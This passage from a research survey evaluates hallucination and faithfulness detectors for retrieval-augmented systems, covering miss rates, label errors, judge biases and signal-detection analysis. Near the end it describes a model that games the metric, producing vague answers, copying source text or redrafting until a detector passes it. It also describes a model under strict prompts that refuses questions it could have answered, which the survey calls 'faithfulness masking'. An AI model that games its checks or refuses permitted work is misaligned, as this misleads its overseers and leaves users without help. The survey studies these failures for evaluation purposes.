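| Unsupported claims passed, of 198 | 28 (14.1%) | 46 (23.2%) |
| Supported claims flagged, of 297 | 79 (27%) | 54 (18%) |
| Balanced accuracy, all claims together | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over the 11 datasets | 73.8% | 73.3% |

Astra flags claims more readily than Jev, so it misses fewer unsupported claims but raises more false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, so these differences cancel out in the score, but they still matter to the user. Astra is the better choice if missing a wrong drug dose would be far worse than an unnecessary check. Jev may be better if reviewers already get more false alarms than they can handle.

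The sample is too small to show whether Astra or Jev is more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for balanced accuracy runs from 68.8% to 78.8% for Astra and from 68.5% to 77.9% for Jev. The difference between them could be anywhere from 5.6 points in Astra's favor to 4.5 points in Jev's. The 9.1-point gap in their miss rates is more certain, with an interval from 4.5 to 13.6 points.

Scores for the individual datasets mean very little here because each dataset contributed only 45 claims, and just four of the 45 from RAGTruth were unsupported. Changing the verdict on one of those four would move the RAGTruth score by 12.5 points and the overall average by 1.1 points, about twice the gap between the two systems. In an earlier run, Jev missed one of the four.

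The study may also underrate Astra. Do Rosario and Atef ran it at low reasoning effort with a prompt that asked for a bare verdict, and on 407 of the 495 claims it did no internal reasoning at all. Raising the effort setting under the same prompt brought balanced accuracy to 74.1% and the miss rate to 13.1%, hardly a change. A prompt that invited the model to work through the evidence might do more, but they did not try one. (They did try sending Jev's less certain cases to Astra, which is a question of escalation.)

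### Hard cases and different applications

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on FaithBench, a deliberately hard benchmark. FaithBench's makers chose 75 articles on which existing detectors disagreed most, each with summaries by ten language models. Among detectors given no examples, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. Using the same prompt for both datasets, GPT-4o scored 82.6% on RAGTruth summaries and 65.9% on FaithBench. GPT-4o was one of the detectors whose disagreements were used to choose the articles, so its FaithBench score reflects difficult cases rather than its average performance.

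The same team proposed a remedy, FaithJudge. Before the judge assesses a summary, it receives the other nine summaries of the same article with the annotators' comments on what is wrong in each. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0%. The model missed 74 of 396 bad summaries (19%) and flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%).

A 15-point gain is large, but FaithJudge requires human annotations of other answers about the same source. That suits a leaderboard, which tests every new model on the same articles. Vectara, where most of the team worked, runs such a leaderboard. A live system that answers new questions from thousands of documents will rarely have these annotations, except perhaps for a few frequently asked questions.

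The 84% figure also excludes the unclear cases. Annotators marked 84 summaries as "benign", meaning they contained something true that was not in the article. FaithJudge passed 50 of them. A strict faithfulness test should fail all 84, so by that standard FaithJudge misses far more than 19%.

Results also depend on the application. In 2025, Sardana tested five detectors on six kinds of question, including questions about financial reports, questions about medical research, and reading comprehension questions that required counting and sorting. The test measured whether a detector gave incorrect answers lower scores than correct ones, so it assessed correctness, not faithfulness. Prometheus was among the best detectors on medical abstracts but of little use on the counting and sorting questions. A simple judge using GPT-4o-mini was near the top on both financial datasets but not on simplified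 explanations of complicated topics, where no detector did very well.

Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model was at or near the top on all six. However, the study's code is in Cleanlab's own repository, so someone else should reproduce the ranking before anyone relies on it. The study's broader finding is that a detector can work well in one application and hardly beat chance in another. That finding doesn't favor any vendor, and it means a company should test a detector on its own documents before trusting it. Sardana also dropped some available datasets after finding widespread errors in their labels.

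### How often the human labels are wrong

Labeling a RAG answer means checking every detail against a long text, and people are not especially good at this. After Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators gave the same label, that label was right 89% of the time.

Agreement helps less than one might expect. If two people who are each right 77% of the time made their mistakes independently, and had only two labels to choose from, a label they agreed on would be right 92% of the time:

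0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92.

TRIVIA+ uses four labels, so the figure should be even higher, because two people who are both wrong could choose different wrong labels. The actual figure is 89%, which suggests that some sentences mislead everyone.

The team therefore collected more votes. For the first third of the data, two annotators labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the remaining two thirds, the team removed the weakest annotators and had three people label everything. Agreement among three annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was still only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority labels are better than any one annotator's, but it is unclear by how much. If they were 90% accurate, a perfect detector would appear to be wrong on one answer in ten.

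In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for wrong labels in 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They had four language models judge each claim. When at least one model disagreed with the human label, further LLM judges checked whether its reasoning was complete and sound. That left 344 claims, which the researchers reviewed by hand, at about four minutes each. The original label was wrong in 117 cases, the claim was ambiguous in 159, and the model was mistaken in 68. Wrong labels made up at least 6.7% of the whole set, and ambiguous claims another 9.1%.

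Careful people could reasonably disagree about many of the ambiguous claims. One claim in a summary of a football report would seem supported only to a reader who knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In other cases, the document gave 1000.3 and the claim gave 1000. The reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the claims in their first pass.

Correcting the labels changed which detectors looked best. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine, behind three reasoning models that had ranked below it. The scores also rose. OpenAI's o1, for example, went from 72.7 to 85.4. This was partly because the procedure only checked labels that a model disagreed with, so its corrections could only help the models. Any claim that the annotators and all four models misjudged in the same way is still mislabeled.

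The true miss rates of Jev and GPT-6 Astra may be lower than 23.2% and 14.1%, because some of the claims they "missed" were probably supported. Jev's three weakest datasets were AggreFact-CNN, ExpertQA and TofuEval-MediaS, with balanced accuracies between 48.7% and 61.5%. Of the 11 datasets, these three also lost the most "unsupported" labels in Seo and colleagues' review. The number fell from 47 to 21 in AggreFact-CNN and from 50 to 29 in ExpertQA, where Astra scored below chance. The size of any difference in the miss rates is unknown, because the review and the comparison of Jev and Astra used different samples, and difficult documents could cause both wrong labels and wrong verdicts.

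### Do people side with the models on a second look?

Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two older sets of news summaries, then had two people review cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in the first dataset (71%) and 55 of 63 in the second (87%).

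The setup favored the models, so this is weaker evidence that the original labels were poor than it appears. The reviewers saw each model's explanation and the exact words it objected to, whereas the original annotators had left only a label. The reviewers were also two of the study's authors, who had not done this kind of work before. In the second dataset, they sided with the models in all 34 cases where both models found an error that the annotators had not, but in only 21 of 29 where both models found nothing wrong. A quoted phrase with a reason attached may be persuasive in itself, which could explain the difference, but the annotators could also have overlooked real errors.

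When only GPT-5 Mini's verdict differed from the label, the reviewers agreed with the model in just 4 of 22 cases across the two datasets. But a fairer test would have hidden the models' reasons from one group of reviewers.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). GPT-4o and the assessors graded nearly 11,000 pairs of a sentence and the passage it cited as full, partial or no support. They gave the same grade in 56% of cases when the assessors worked from scratch, and in 72% when the assessors could see GPT-4o's grade first. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain some of the difference, but seeing GPT-4o's grade probably did make the assessors more likely to agree with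 it.

An independent person then regraded 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Among those from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had overlooked supporting sentences in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked a sentence as supported when the passage contained no support for it, perhaps because they knew the topic.

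This is better evidence in the models' favor than the adjudication study, because no model's reasoning could influence the result, but it comes from a single person. It also shows how much a detector's score depends on whose labels it is scored against. GPT-4o found at least partial support in 61% of the pairs that the assessors, working from scratch, graded as having none. That is a very high miss rate if the assessors were right, but GPT-4o may have been right in many of those cases.

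The disagreements had much less effect on the ranking of the competing RAG systems, which GPT-4o and the assessors put in similar orders. The organizers kept both kinds of grading in the following round, with the open model GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

### Labels from a language model

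Human labeling can be slow and error-prone, and a strong model could write the labels instead. Chen and colleagues tested this by having an LLM judge label the TRIVIA+ answers and scoring the other detectors against its labels rather than the human ones.

| Detector | F1 on human labels | F1 on LLM-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| LLM judge with optimized prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
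| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The LLM-made labels matched the human ones only 74.9% of the time, but scoring against them made the judge with three examples look excellent instead of mediocre. This judge was almost the same as the one that wrote the labels, so both made the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a success. The four detectors score within 0.03 of each other on human labels, while the two judges are far ahead on LLM-made labels. Random mistakes in the labels lower the score instead. When the team flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the score of the judge with three examples fell to 0.613.

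A published F1 score above 0.9 is weak evidence that a detector is accurate until you know who or what wrote the labels. If a model from the same family as the detector wrote them, the score mostly measures how similar the two models are.

The problem persists with newer models. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had seven LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. A human annotator labeled the same answers, and a second person labeled 300 of them. The two people agreed well (kappa 0.81), but all the automated methods agreed substantially less with the first annotator.

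One cause was the judge's instructions. Valjakka and colleagues wanted to know whether the answers were correct, and each question came with a short reference answer. A judge told to reject anything the reference does not support will reject a correct answer that adds a true detail. Changing the prompt to ask about correctness improved agreement for most combinations of judge and answering model, though a more capable judge was not always less prone to the problem. RAG evaluation usually has the opposite problem, because its labels should measure faithfulness, and a judge or annotator who accepts true additions will pass answers that the context does not support.

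### What these error rates mean in ordinary use

A miss rate and a false-alarm rate do not yet tell an operator how many answers to expect in the review queue, or how many bad ones get through. That also depends on how many answers are unfaithful to begin with. If π is that share, R the detector's recall and F its false-alarm rate, then

- share of answers flagged = πR + (1 − π)F
- share of flags that are right = πR / (share flagged)
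- share of passed answers that are unfaithful = π(1 − R) / (1 − share flagged)

On TRIVIA+, the plain LLM judge had a recall of 0.821 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.29. The table applies these rates to different shares of unfaithful answers. The share in the last row is close to that in TRIVIA+.

| Unfaithful answers | Flagged | Flags that are right | Passed answers still unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
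| 1% | 29% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 32% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 40% | 42% | 5.9% |
| 35% | 48% | 60% | 12% |

If 5% of answers are unfaithful, as in the earlier example, the judge passes about 684 of every 1,000 answers, and nine of those are unfaithful. Users who are shown only the passed answers see an unfaithful one 1.3% of the time instead of 5%. However, somebody has to deal with the answers the judge doesn't pass, which are nearly a third of the total and mostly sound.

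Improving the RAG system does little to reduce the review workload. If the share of unfaithful answers falls from 5% to 1%, the judge still flags 29% of all answers, because almost all the flags are false alarms on sound answers. Reducing the number of answers to review would require a lower false-alarm rate.

By the same arithmetic, in a set of 1,000 claims with 50 unsupported ones, GPT-6 Astra would miss 7 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 253 supported ones. Jev would miss 12 and wrongly flag about 173. Whether 80 fewer false alarms justify five more missed errors depends on what the claims are about.

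All of this assumes that both rates carry over from the benchmark to the system being checked, and they may not. TRIVIA+ is weighted toward questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Chen and colleagues found that detectors did about equally well at different levels of overlap, which is somewhat reassuring. But the rates will probably be worse for a system with longer contexts than the benchmark's, and they may be better with a newer judge.

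Wrong labels also distort detectors' scores more when unfaithful answers are rare. Suppose an operator has people label 1,000 of the system's own answers, 50 of which are unfaithful. The labelers catch all 50 but also mistakenly mark 5% of the 950 faithful answers as unfaithful. That makes about 98 answers labeled unfaithful, nearly half of them wrongly. A perfect detector scored against those labels would appear to miss nearly half of the unfaithful answers.

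## Which errors do faithfulness metrics and LLM judges make, and why?

Two detectors with the same miss rate can miss different kinds of hallucinations. One may accept a wrong number that is close to the right one, while another may accept any true statement, even if the context doesn't contain it. Many of these errors result from how the detector works, so an operator who knows the method can often predict them.

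### Claims that change when a model splits them

Claim pipelines split an answer into statements and check each one separately, so each statement has to keep the context it needs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires an extracted claim to be understandable on its own and to mean the same as it did in the answer. "It should be halved in kidney disease" fails the first condition because the reader can't tell what "it" is. "The dose is 5 mg" fails the second if the original was "The dose is 5 mg for adults without kidney disease".

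*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. The existing tool RefChecker breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object. It extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as one triple and puts the year and the exclusion in others. A source that counts the overseas departments would contradict the first triple, even though the original sentence was right.

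Such losses are fairly common. Liu and colleagues had two language models review the claims that different tools extracted from long GPT-4 answers. The models judged that 7% to 9% of RefChecker's triples did not follow from the text they came from, and that 8% to 9% left a pronoun or similar reference unresolved. For VeriScore, which keeps full sentences with their qualifiers, the rates were 3% to 4% for claims that did not follow and 2% to 3% for unresolved references.

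Splitting claims into parts also reduced accuracy. On a collection of short claims assembled by Seo and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.5-397B had an F1 of 86.2 when it checked each claim whole. Its F1 fell to 83.6 when VeriScore split the claims and 81.1 when RefChecker did. With TriQua, which attaches qualifiers such as the year to the claim they belong to, it was 85.9. A smaller Qwen model scored four points lower with TriQua than when it checked claims whole, mostly because it rejected supported claims. One failed part is enough to reject the whole claim, so splitting a claim into more parts makes rejection more likely.

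The more dangerous error is accepting a false answer whose individual claims are all correct. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had GPT-4o-mini retell 1,303 summaries of TV episodes and books with the same events in a different order. In one example, a man's violence is followed by a breakup and then by the woman's outing with someone else. In the reordered version, the outing appears to have provoked the violence.

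Zheng and colleagues measured how often a detector gave the true summary a higher score than a reordered one. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini as its checker, did so 50.5% of the time, which is chance. GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary did so 64.2% of the time, the best result among the detectors they tested. These models were small or are now old, and a current judge reading the whole text might do much better. But FActScore's failure has little to do with the model, because every event in a reordered summary is in the source, and a better checker would only pass those events more reliably.

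A checker that treats a multi-part statement as one unit may approve it when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern repeatedly in its error analysis.

### Support spread over several passages

Methods like SummaC need a single source sentence that entails the answer, so they flag sound answers that depend on more than one sentence. Suppose a drug leaflet reads "The adult dose is 5 mg daily" on the first page and "Halve the dose in kidney disease" on the second. The answer "Adults with kidney disease take 2.5 mg daily" follows from the two sentences together but from neither alone, so these methods flag it. Checking the answer against larger blocks of text helps only if both sentences fall in the same block.

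Splitting up the answer, like splitting up the source, can make checking less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested this on the part of Seo and colleagues' collection made up of claims that require combining several facts. They got an F1 of 83.9 when they checked the claims whole and 77.7 when they checked RefChecker's triples. Checking VeriScore's full sentences gave nearly the same F1 as checking whole claims, 83.6, probably because the sentences keep the words that link one fact to the next.

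A detector can also miss an error when it has only part of the evidence. *FinGround* (2026), which presents a detector for answers about company finances, attributes 29% of the detector's misses to figures that depended on a chain of values that the system had only partly retrieved.

A language model can fail to use evidence that is in its context. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted ten invented facts into text from Balzac's novels, filling each model's context to its limit. GPT-5-mini answered all ten questions about the facts when most of the facts were near the beginning or the end, and none when they clustered around the middle. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the models were answering questions rather than checking answers. Each arrangement was also tested only once per prompt. But a judge also has to find evidence in its context,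 so it may overlook the same places.

### Numbers, negation and scope

A detector that relies on similar wording will score a right answer and a wrong one almost the same if they differ by only a word or a character. If the source says "Adults take 5 mg daily" and the answer says "Patients take 5 mg daily", one changed word extends the dose to children. Deleting the decimal point from "2.5 mg" makes the dose ten times larger.

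*FinGround*'s detector caught 71.4% of 50 financial claims whose figures were wrong by no more than 5%. Most of those it missed were percentages off by no more than 0.3 points and amounts of money off by about 2%. Checking figures against a set tolerance caught 89% of these near-misses but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 points. *FinGround* recommends that a person verify every number where small errors matter.

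Changed numbers are sometimes easier to catch than changed wording, however. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93.1% of the changes that altered only a number, but 81.1% of moderate rewrites, which altered more of the wording. The model could compare a changed number with earlier steps, whereas a fluent rewrite contains no such obvious mismatch. A capable judge given the leaflet would probably notice 5 mg in place of 2.5 mg. It is more likely to accept a figure that could be a rounded version of the right one, or a sentence that drops "adults".

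Adding the word "not" can reverse whether a claim is labeled a hallucination. In examples from *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), adding "not" to a true claim about FC Bayern Munich makes it a hallucination, and adding "did not" to a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen corrects it.

Rewording a text can also change a detector's score even when the meaning stays the same. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that rephrasing summaries in this way shifted the scores of all six metrics it tested. One metric consistently failed on logically equivalent negations, such as "not absent" for "present".

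### What the judge already knows

An LLM judge may use its own knowledge even when told to use only the context. In the *Romeo and Juliet* example, the judge has to reject a statement that it learned was true in training. Conversely, if the leaflet is out of date, the judge has to accept a dose that it learned was wrong.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, with instructions to grade the candidate against the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a false one. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was "Bing Russell", the name of an actor. A judge that follows its instructions should mark "Bing Russell" as correct and "Shere Khan" as incorrect.

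The table shows how often three of the judges failed to do so. Each range covers four sets of questions and two ways of choosing the false reference.

| Judge | Passed a true answer that the reference did not support | Rejected a false answer that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% to 8.2% | 0% to 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% to 14.5% | 20.1% to 86.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.7% to 76.9% | 0.2% to 52.9% |

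Qwen-2.5-72B often accepted answers that were true but unsupported by the reference. GPT-4o rarely did, but it rejected many false answers that agreed with the reference. Both did worst on science questions with randomly chosen references, where the judges' own knowledge was firm and the references were often absurd.

The cause does seem to be a conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer. When Lee and colleagues used a false reference that matched the judge's own answer, it graded about as accurately as with the true one. On the science questions with random references, GPT-4o's accuracy was 49 points lower than with true references. Telling it to rely solely on the reference narrowed the gap to 34 points, but asking it to reason step by step widened it to 66. In the 50 transcripts that Lee and colleagues inspected, the judge's reasoning led it to disregard the reference.

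Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models get larger, which is true within the model families they compared. But GPT-5 barely has it, and a reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did much better than the ordinary version. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that newer models may be worse, based on how GPT-5.2 behaved when documents contradicted its knowledge, but the judge it examined was GPT-4o, so GPT-5's results are more direct evidence. Both GPT-5's successes and GPT-4o's failures involved short reference answers, and the rates may differ with several pages of retrieved text.

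An operator can easily test for this by giving the judge well-known true statements together with documents that don't mention them. If the judge marks a statement as supported, it must have relied on its own knowledge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests a similar check for the model that writes the answers. If its answers are the same with and without retrieval, it may not be using the documents.

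### Length, order and authorship

Early LLM judges had well-documented biases toward longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which judges picked the better of two answers or rated their quality. The judges were not assessing faithfulness, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how these biases affect hallucination detection.

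The order in which answers are shown still affects some current judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in spring 2026, showing each pair of answers in both orders. A judge without order bias would choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of that and Gemini 3.1 Pro within 3.8, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts each time it repeated the test, so swapping the answers will reveal this bias but rerunning the judge will not.

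A judge that sees one answer at a time can't favor one answer over another, but the position of an error within a text may still affect whether the judge catches it. In *C2-Faith*, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught errors near the end of a chain of reasoning more often than errors near the beginning.

The findings on length conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and a judge's preference, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer had been padded. On a scale where 0 means no preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 in favor of the longer answer and Llama 3.3 70B +0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter one. Norman and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found almost no correlation. Padding is probably the better test, because in ordinary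 pairs the longer answer may also be more complete. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) suggests progress, with a susceptibility to length bias of about 66% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But length bias has not clearly disappeared, and a new judge may still have it.

Models' preference for their own work looks weaker than it once did. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. GPT-5.5 rated its own choices 0.86 points higher than the others', but other judges also tended to rate the strong selectors' choices highly. The average self-preference was practically zero after Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and for how harsh each judge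 was, and excluded two judges that barely used the scale (at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores).

The preference returned when the prompt said who had made the choices. The same choices scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges showed this effect. The obvious precaution is not to tell a judge who wrote the answer. However, the experiment contained no model-written text, so it did not test whether judges still favor a familiar writing style.

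LLM judges may also be inconsistent. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that Llama 3.1 70B's ratings of answers conflicted with its choices between them in 23% of pairs. They attribute this partly to five-point scales, on which answers of different quality can get the same rating.

### What counts as supported

Some disagreements between judges are really disagreements about the question. Three published definitions show how much room there is:

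- The judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) allows paraphrase and direct inference, but the inference must be strictly logical and use only the text.
- Si and colleagues count a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document.
- The prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) counts an answer as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if the task implies that the answer must rest on the context and it does not.

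The table applies these definitions to the leaflet, which reads "5 mg daily for adults; 2.5 mg in kidney disease". The last column covers the case where the judge decides that the question did not require an answer from the leaflet.

| Claim | Strictly logical inference | Generic reader | Clear contradiction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with kidney disease take half the usual dose. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
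| The drug is riskier for people with kidney disease. | Unsupported | Disputed | Supported |
| Take the drug with food. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

The second claim is a reasonable inference, since a lower dose usually means a higher risk, but the leaflet does not give the reason. Careful people will disagree about it, as they did about many of the ambiguous claims that Seo and colleagues found in existing benchmarks. Hedged wording causes similar problems. Just over half of the false alarms in *FinGround*'s error analysis involved phrases such as "may" or "could potentially".

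For RAG, the third definition leaves a lot to the judge, which must first determine whether the task required a grounded answer. A prompt can leave less to the judge by stating that a grounded answer was required and by including a few worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable inferences.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A judge that flags more answers after a change of prompt may have become better at finding errors, or just stricter. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, can distinguish the two. It models the judge as giving each answer a level of suspicion and rejecting every answer above a threshold. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the sound and unsound answers lie on that scale, and a judge that only becomes stricter lowers its threshold without changing its sensitivity.

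Let H be the share of unsupported answers that the judge rejects and F its false-alarm rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to reject.

GPT-6 Astra and the small checker Jev had nearly equal balanced accuracy but different miss rates. Their error rates on the 495 claims give a d′ of 1.70 for Astra and 1.64 for Jev, so they were about equally good at telling supported from unsupported claims. The values of c were −0.22 for Astra and +0.09 for Jev, so most of the difference in their miss rates came from Astra's greater readiness to reject claims.

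We can use the same arithmetic to predict the effect of a stricter prompt if it moves only the threshold. The older LLM judge on TRIVIA+ caught about 83% of unfaithful answers and falsely flagged 29% of sound ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. At that sensitivity, it would have to flag nearly half of the sound answers to catch 93% of the unfaithful ones. Catching 93% with fewer false alarms would require a better judge or giving the judge better evidence.

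### Answers that come with an account of their own checking

Agentic systems often return an answer with a description of the steps behind it, such as searching, comparing sources and verifying the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to the opposite of a worry developers may have, that a second model will trust a confident description and stop looking for errors.

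Five LLM judges checked 19 restaurant recommendations. In one, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The judge sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from Yelp reviews and a recommendation, which either meets all the criteria or fails exactly one. Whenever a recommendation was wrong, the excerpts included the review that disproved it.

The recommendation came with one of four accounts of the work behind it:

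- no account
- a short summary in four steps
- a longer walk through each criterion
- the longer version plus a claim to have double-checked one criterion, which was the violated one if the recommendation was wrong

In half of the cases, each excerpt also included the name of the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

Despite the accounts, detection of wrong recommendations stayed at 99% or more at every level across all five judges, and they named the violated criterion in 98% of correct rejections. But some judges became much more likely to reject correct recommendations, as their false-alarm rates in the table show.

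| Judge | No labels: no account | No labels: fullest account | Labels: no account | Labels: fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two judges' false-alarm rates changed less. Without labels, the rate rose from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, and these increases could be due to chance.

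Accuracy alone would suggest that the judges had become less capable. Without labels, it fell from 80% to 70% across all five. But d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so what changed was mainly the threshold. (With detection so close to 100%, d′ is hard to estimate precisely, and small changes in it mean little.)

Missing labels explained part of the problem. Without labels, about 60% of the wrongful rejections cited an inability to tell which restaurant a review was about, and with labels, none did. The remaining rejections often treated a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it. Longer accounts contain more claims that a judge could find unconfirmed, but length alone is an unlikely cause, since the longest account produced no more false alarms overall than the second longest.

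The extra strictness prevented few missed errors and caused many more false alarms. Without labels, going from no account to the detailed one lowered the miss rate from 1.4% to 0% and raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. At those rates, among 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, the detailed account would prevent about one missed error and cause about 200 additional false alarms. Confidence scores also didn't reveal the false alarms of the most affected judge, Qwen3-Next, whose average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

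The experiment covered only restaurant recommendations, and the judge could always see the decisive review. It could not show whether a persuasive account might still lead a judge to miss an error when the evidence is missing or buried in a long document. For RAG, the results support two easy steps, labeling each passage with the document and subject it belongs to and removing the answering model's claims about how careful it was before the judge sees the answer.

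### High scores from refusals

A metric that only counts hallucinations would give a perfect score to a system that refused every question, because "I don't know" makes no claim about the documents and so can't be unfaithful to them.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". They hid invented facts in Balzac's novels and also asked about things the text did not mention. Their faithfulness score measures how well a model avoids making up answers. They ran each test with an ordinary prompt and again with added strict instructions, including "Don't make it up".

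When GPT-5-mini's context was full, at 272,000 tokens, the stricter prompt raised its faithfulness from 73% to 90%. But its accuracy fell from 89% to 72% on facts stated in the text, and from 88% to 68% on questions that required an inference. Much of the apparent improvement coincided with refusals to answer questions it could have answered. The effect was smaller for DeepSeek V3.2, whose faithfulness rose from 84% to 87% while its accuracy on stated facts fell from 99% to 97%. The prompt made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5.

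A small example shows how to spot the problem. Two hypothetical systems each answer 100 questions, all of which the context can answer.

| | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Refusals | Score if refusals count as faithful | Supported share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 84% |
| System B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 83% |

System B has the better headline score, but it is no more reliable when it answers, and it leaves 40 users without help. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) avoids this confusion by classifying responses as correct, incorrect or "I don't know". When a system refuses, evaluators also need to check whether the context contained the answer, because refusing is the right response if it did not.

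### Training or selecting answers to pass the metric

These weaknesses matter more once a system uses the metric to choose its answers. A metric that ignores omissions, for example, will steer the system toward vague answers. "The dose depends on the patient" is safer than giving both doses because it contains almost nothing that could be wrong. Some methods set a target number of facts and mark down answers that fall short, but Liu and colleagues point out that someone must then decide how many facts a good answer needs.

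Retrying has a similar effect. Suppose a system rewrites an answer until the detector passes it, and the detector misses 17% of unsupported answers. On a question where every draft is unsupported, the chance that at least one of five drafts gets through is

1 − 0.83⁵ = 61%.

With ten drafts, the chance that at least one erroneous draft passes the detector is 84%, assuming the detector's mistakes on the drafts are independent. If it makes the same mistake every time, the first draft will pass, and if it reliably catches the error, none will. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, but the miss rate measured on single answers will understate how often errors get through in any system that redrafts until an answer passes.

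Training a model against the metric could go further, because the model would get many thousands of attempts at finding what passes. Without any intent to deceive, it might learn to copy long stretches of the source, refuse difficult questions, or add true details that the judge recognizes. How quickly this would happen with current detectors is unknown, because the studies above didn't train an answering model against them.

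A second detector that isn't used for training or selection can give some warning, particularly if it works differently from the first. If the first detector's score keeps rising and the second's does not, the system is probably learning to satisfy the metric. Neither score measures how useful the answers are, so someone also has to track how many questions the system still answers and how fully.

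## What does checking a citation prove?

A detector usually compares an answer with everything the retriever returned. A citation narrows the comparison to one passage, which a reader can open and check. People call a citation "checked" whether they have only confirmed that the link loads or a lawyer has confirmed that the cited case still governs the question. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. For a RAG system, these expand into six *provenance checks*, or tests of where a statement comes from.

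| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The source exists | The link or document number leads to a real document | Whether the system ever retrieved it | A program |
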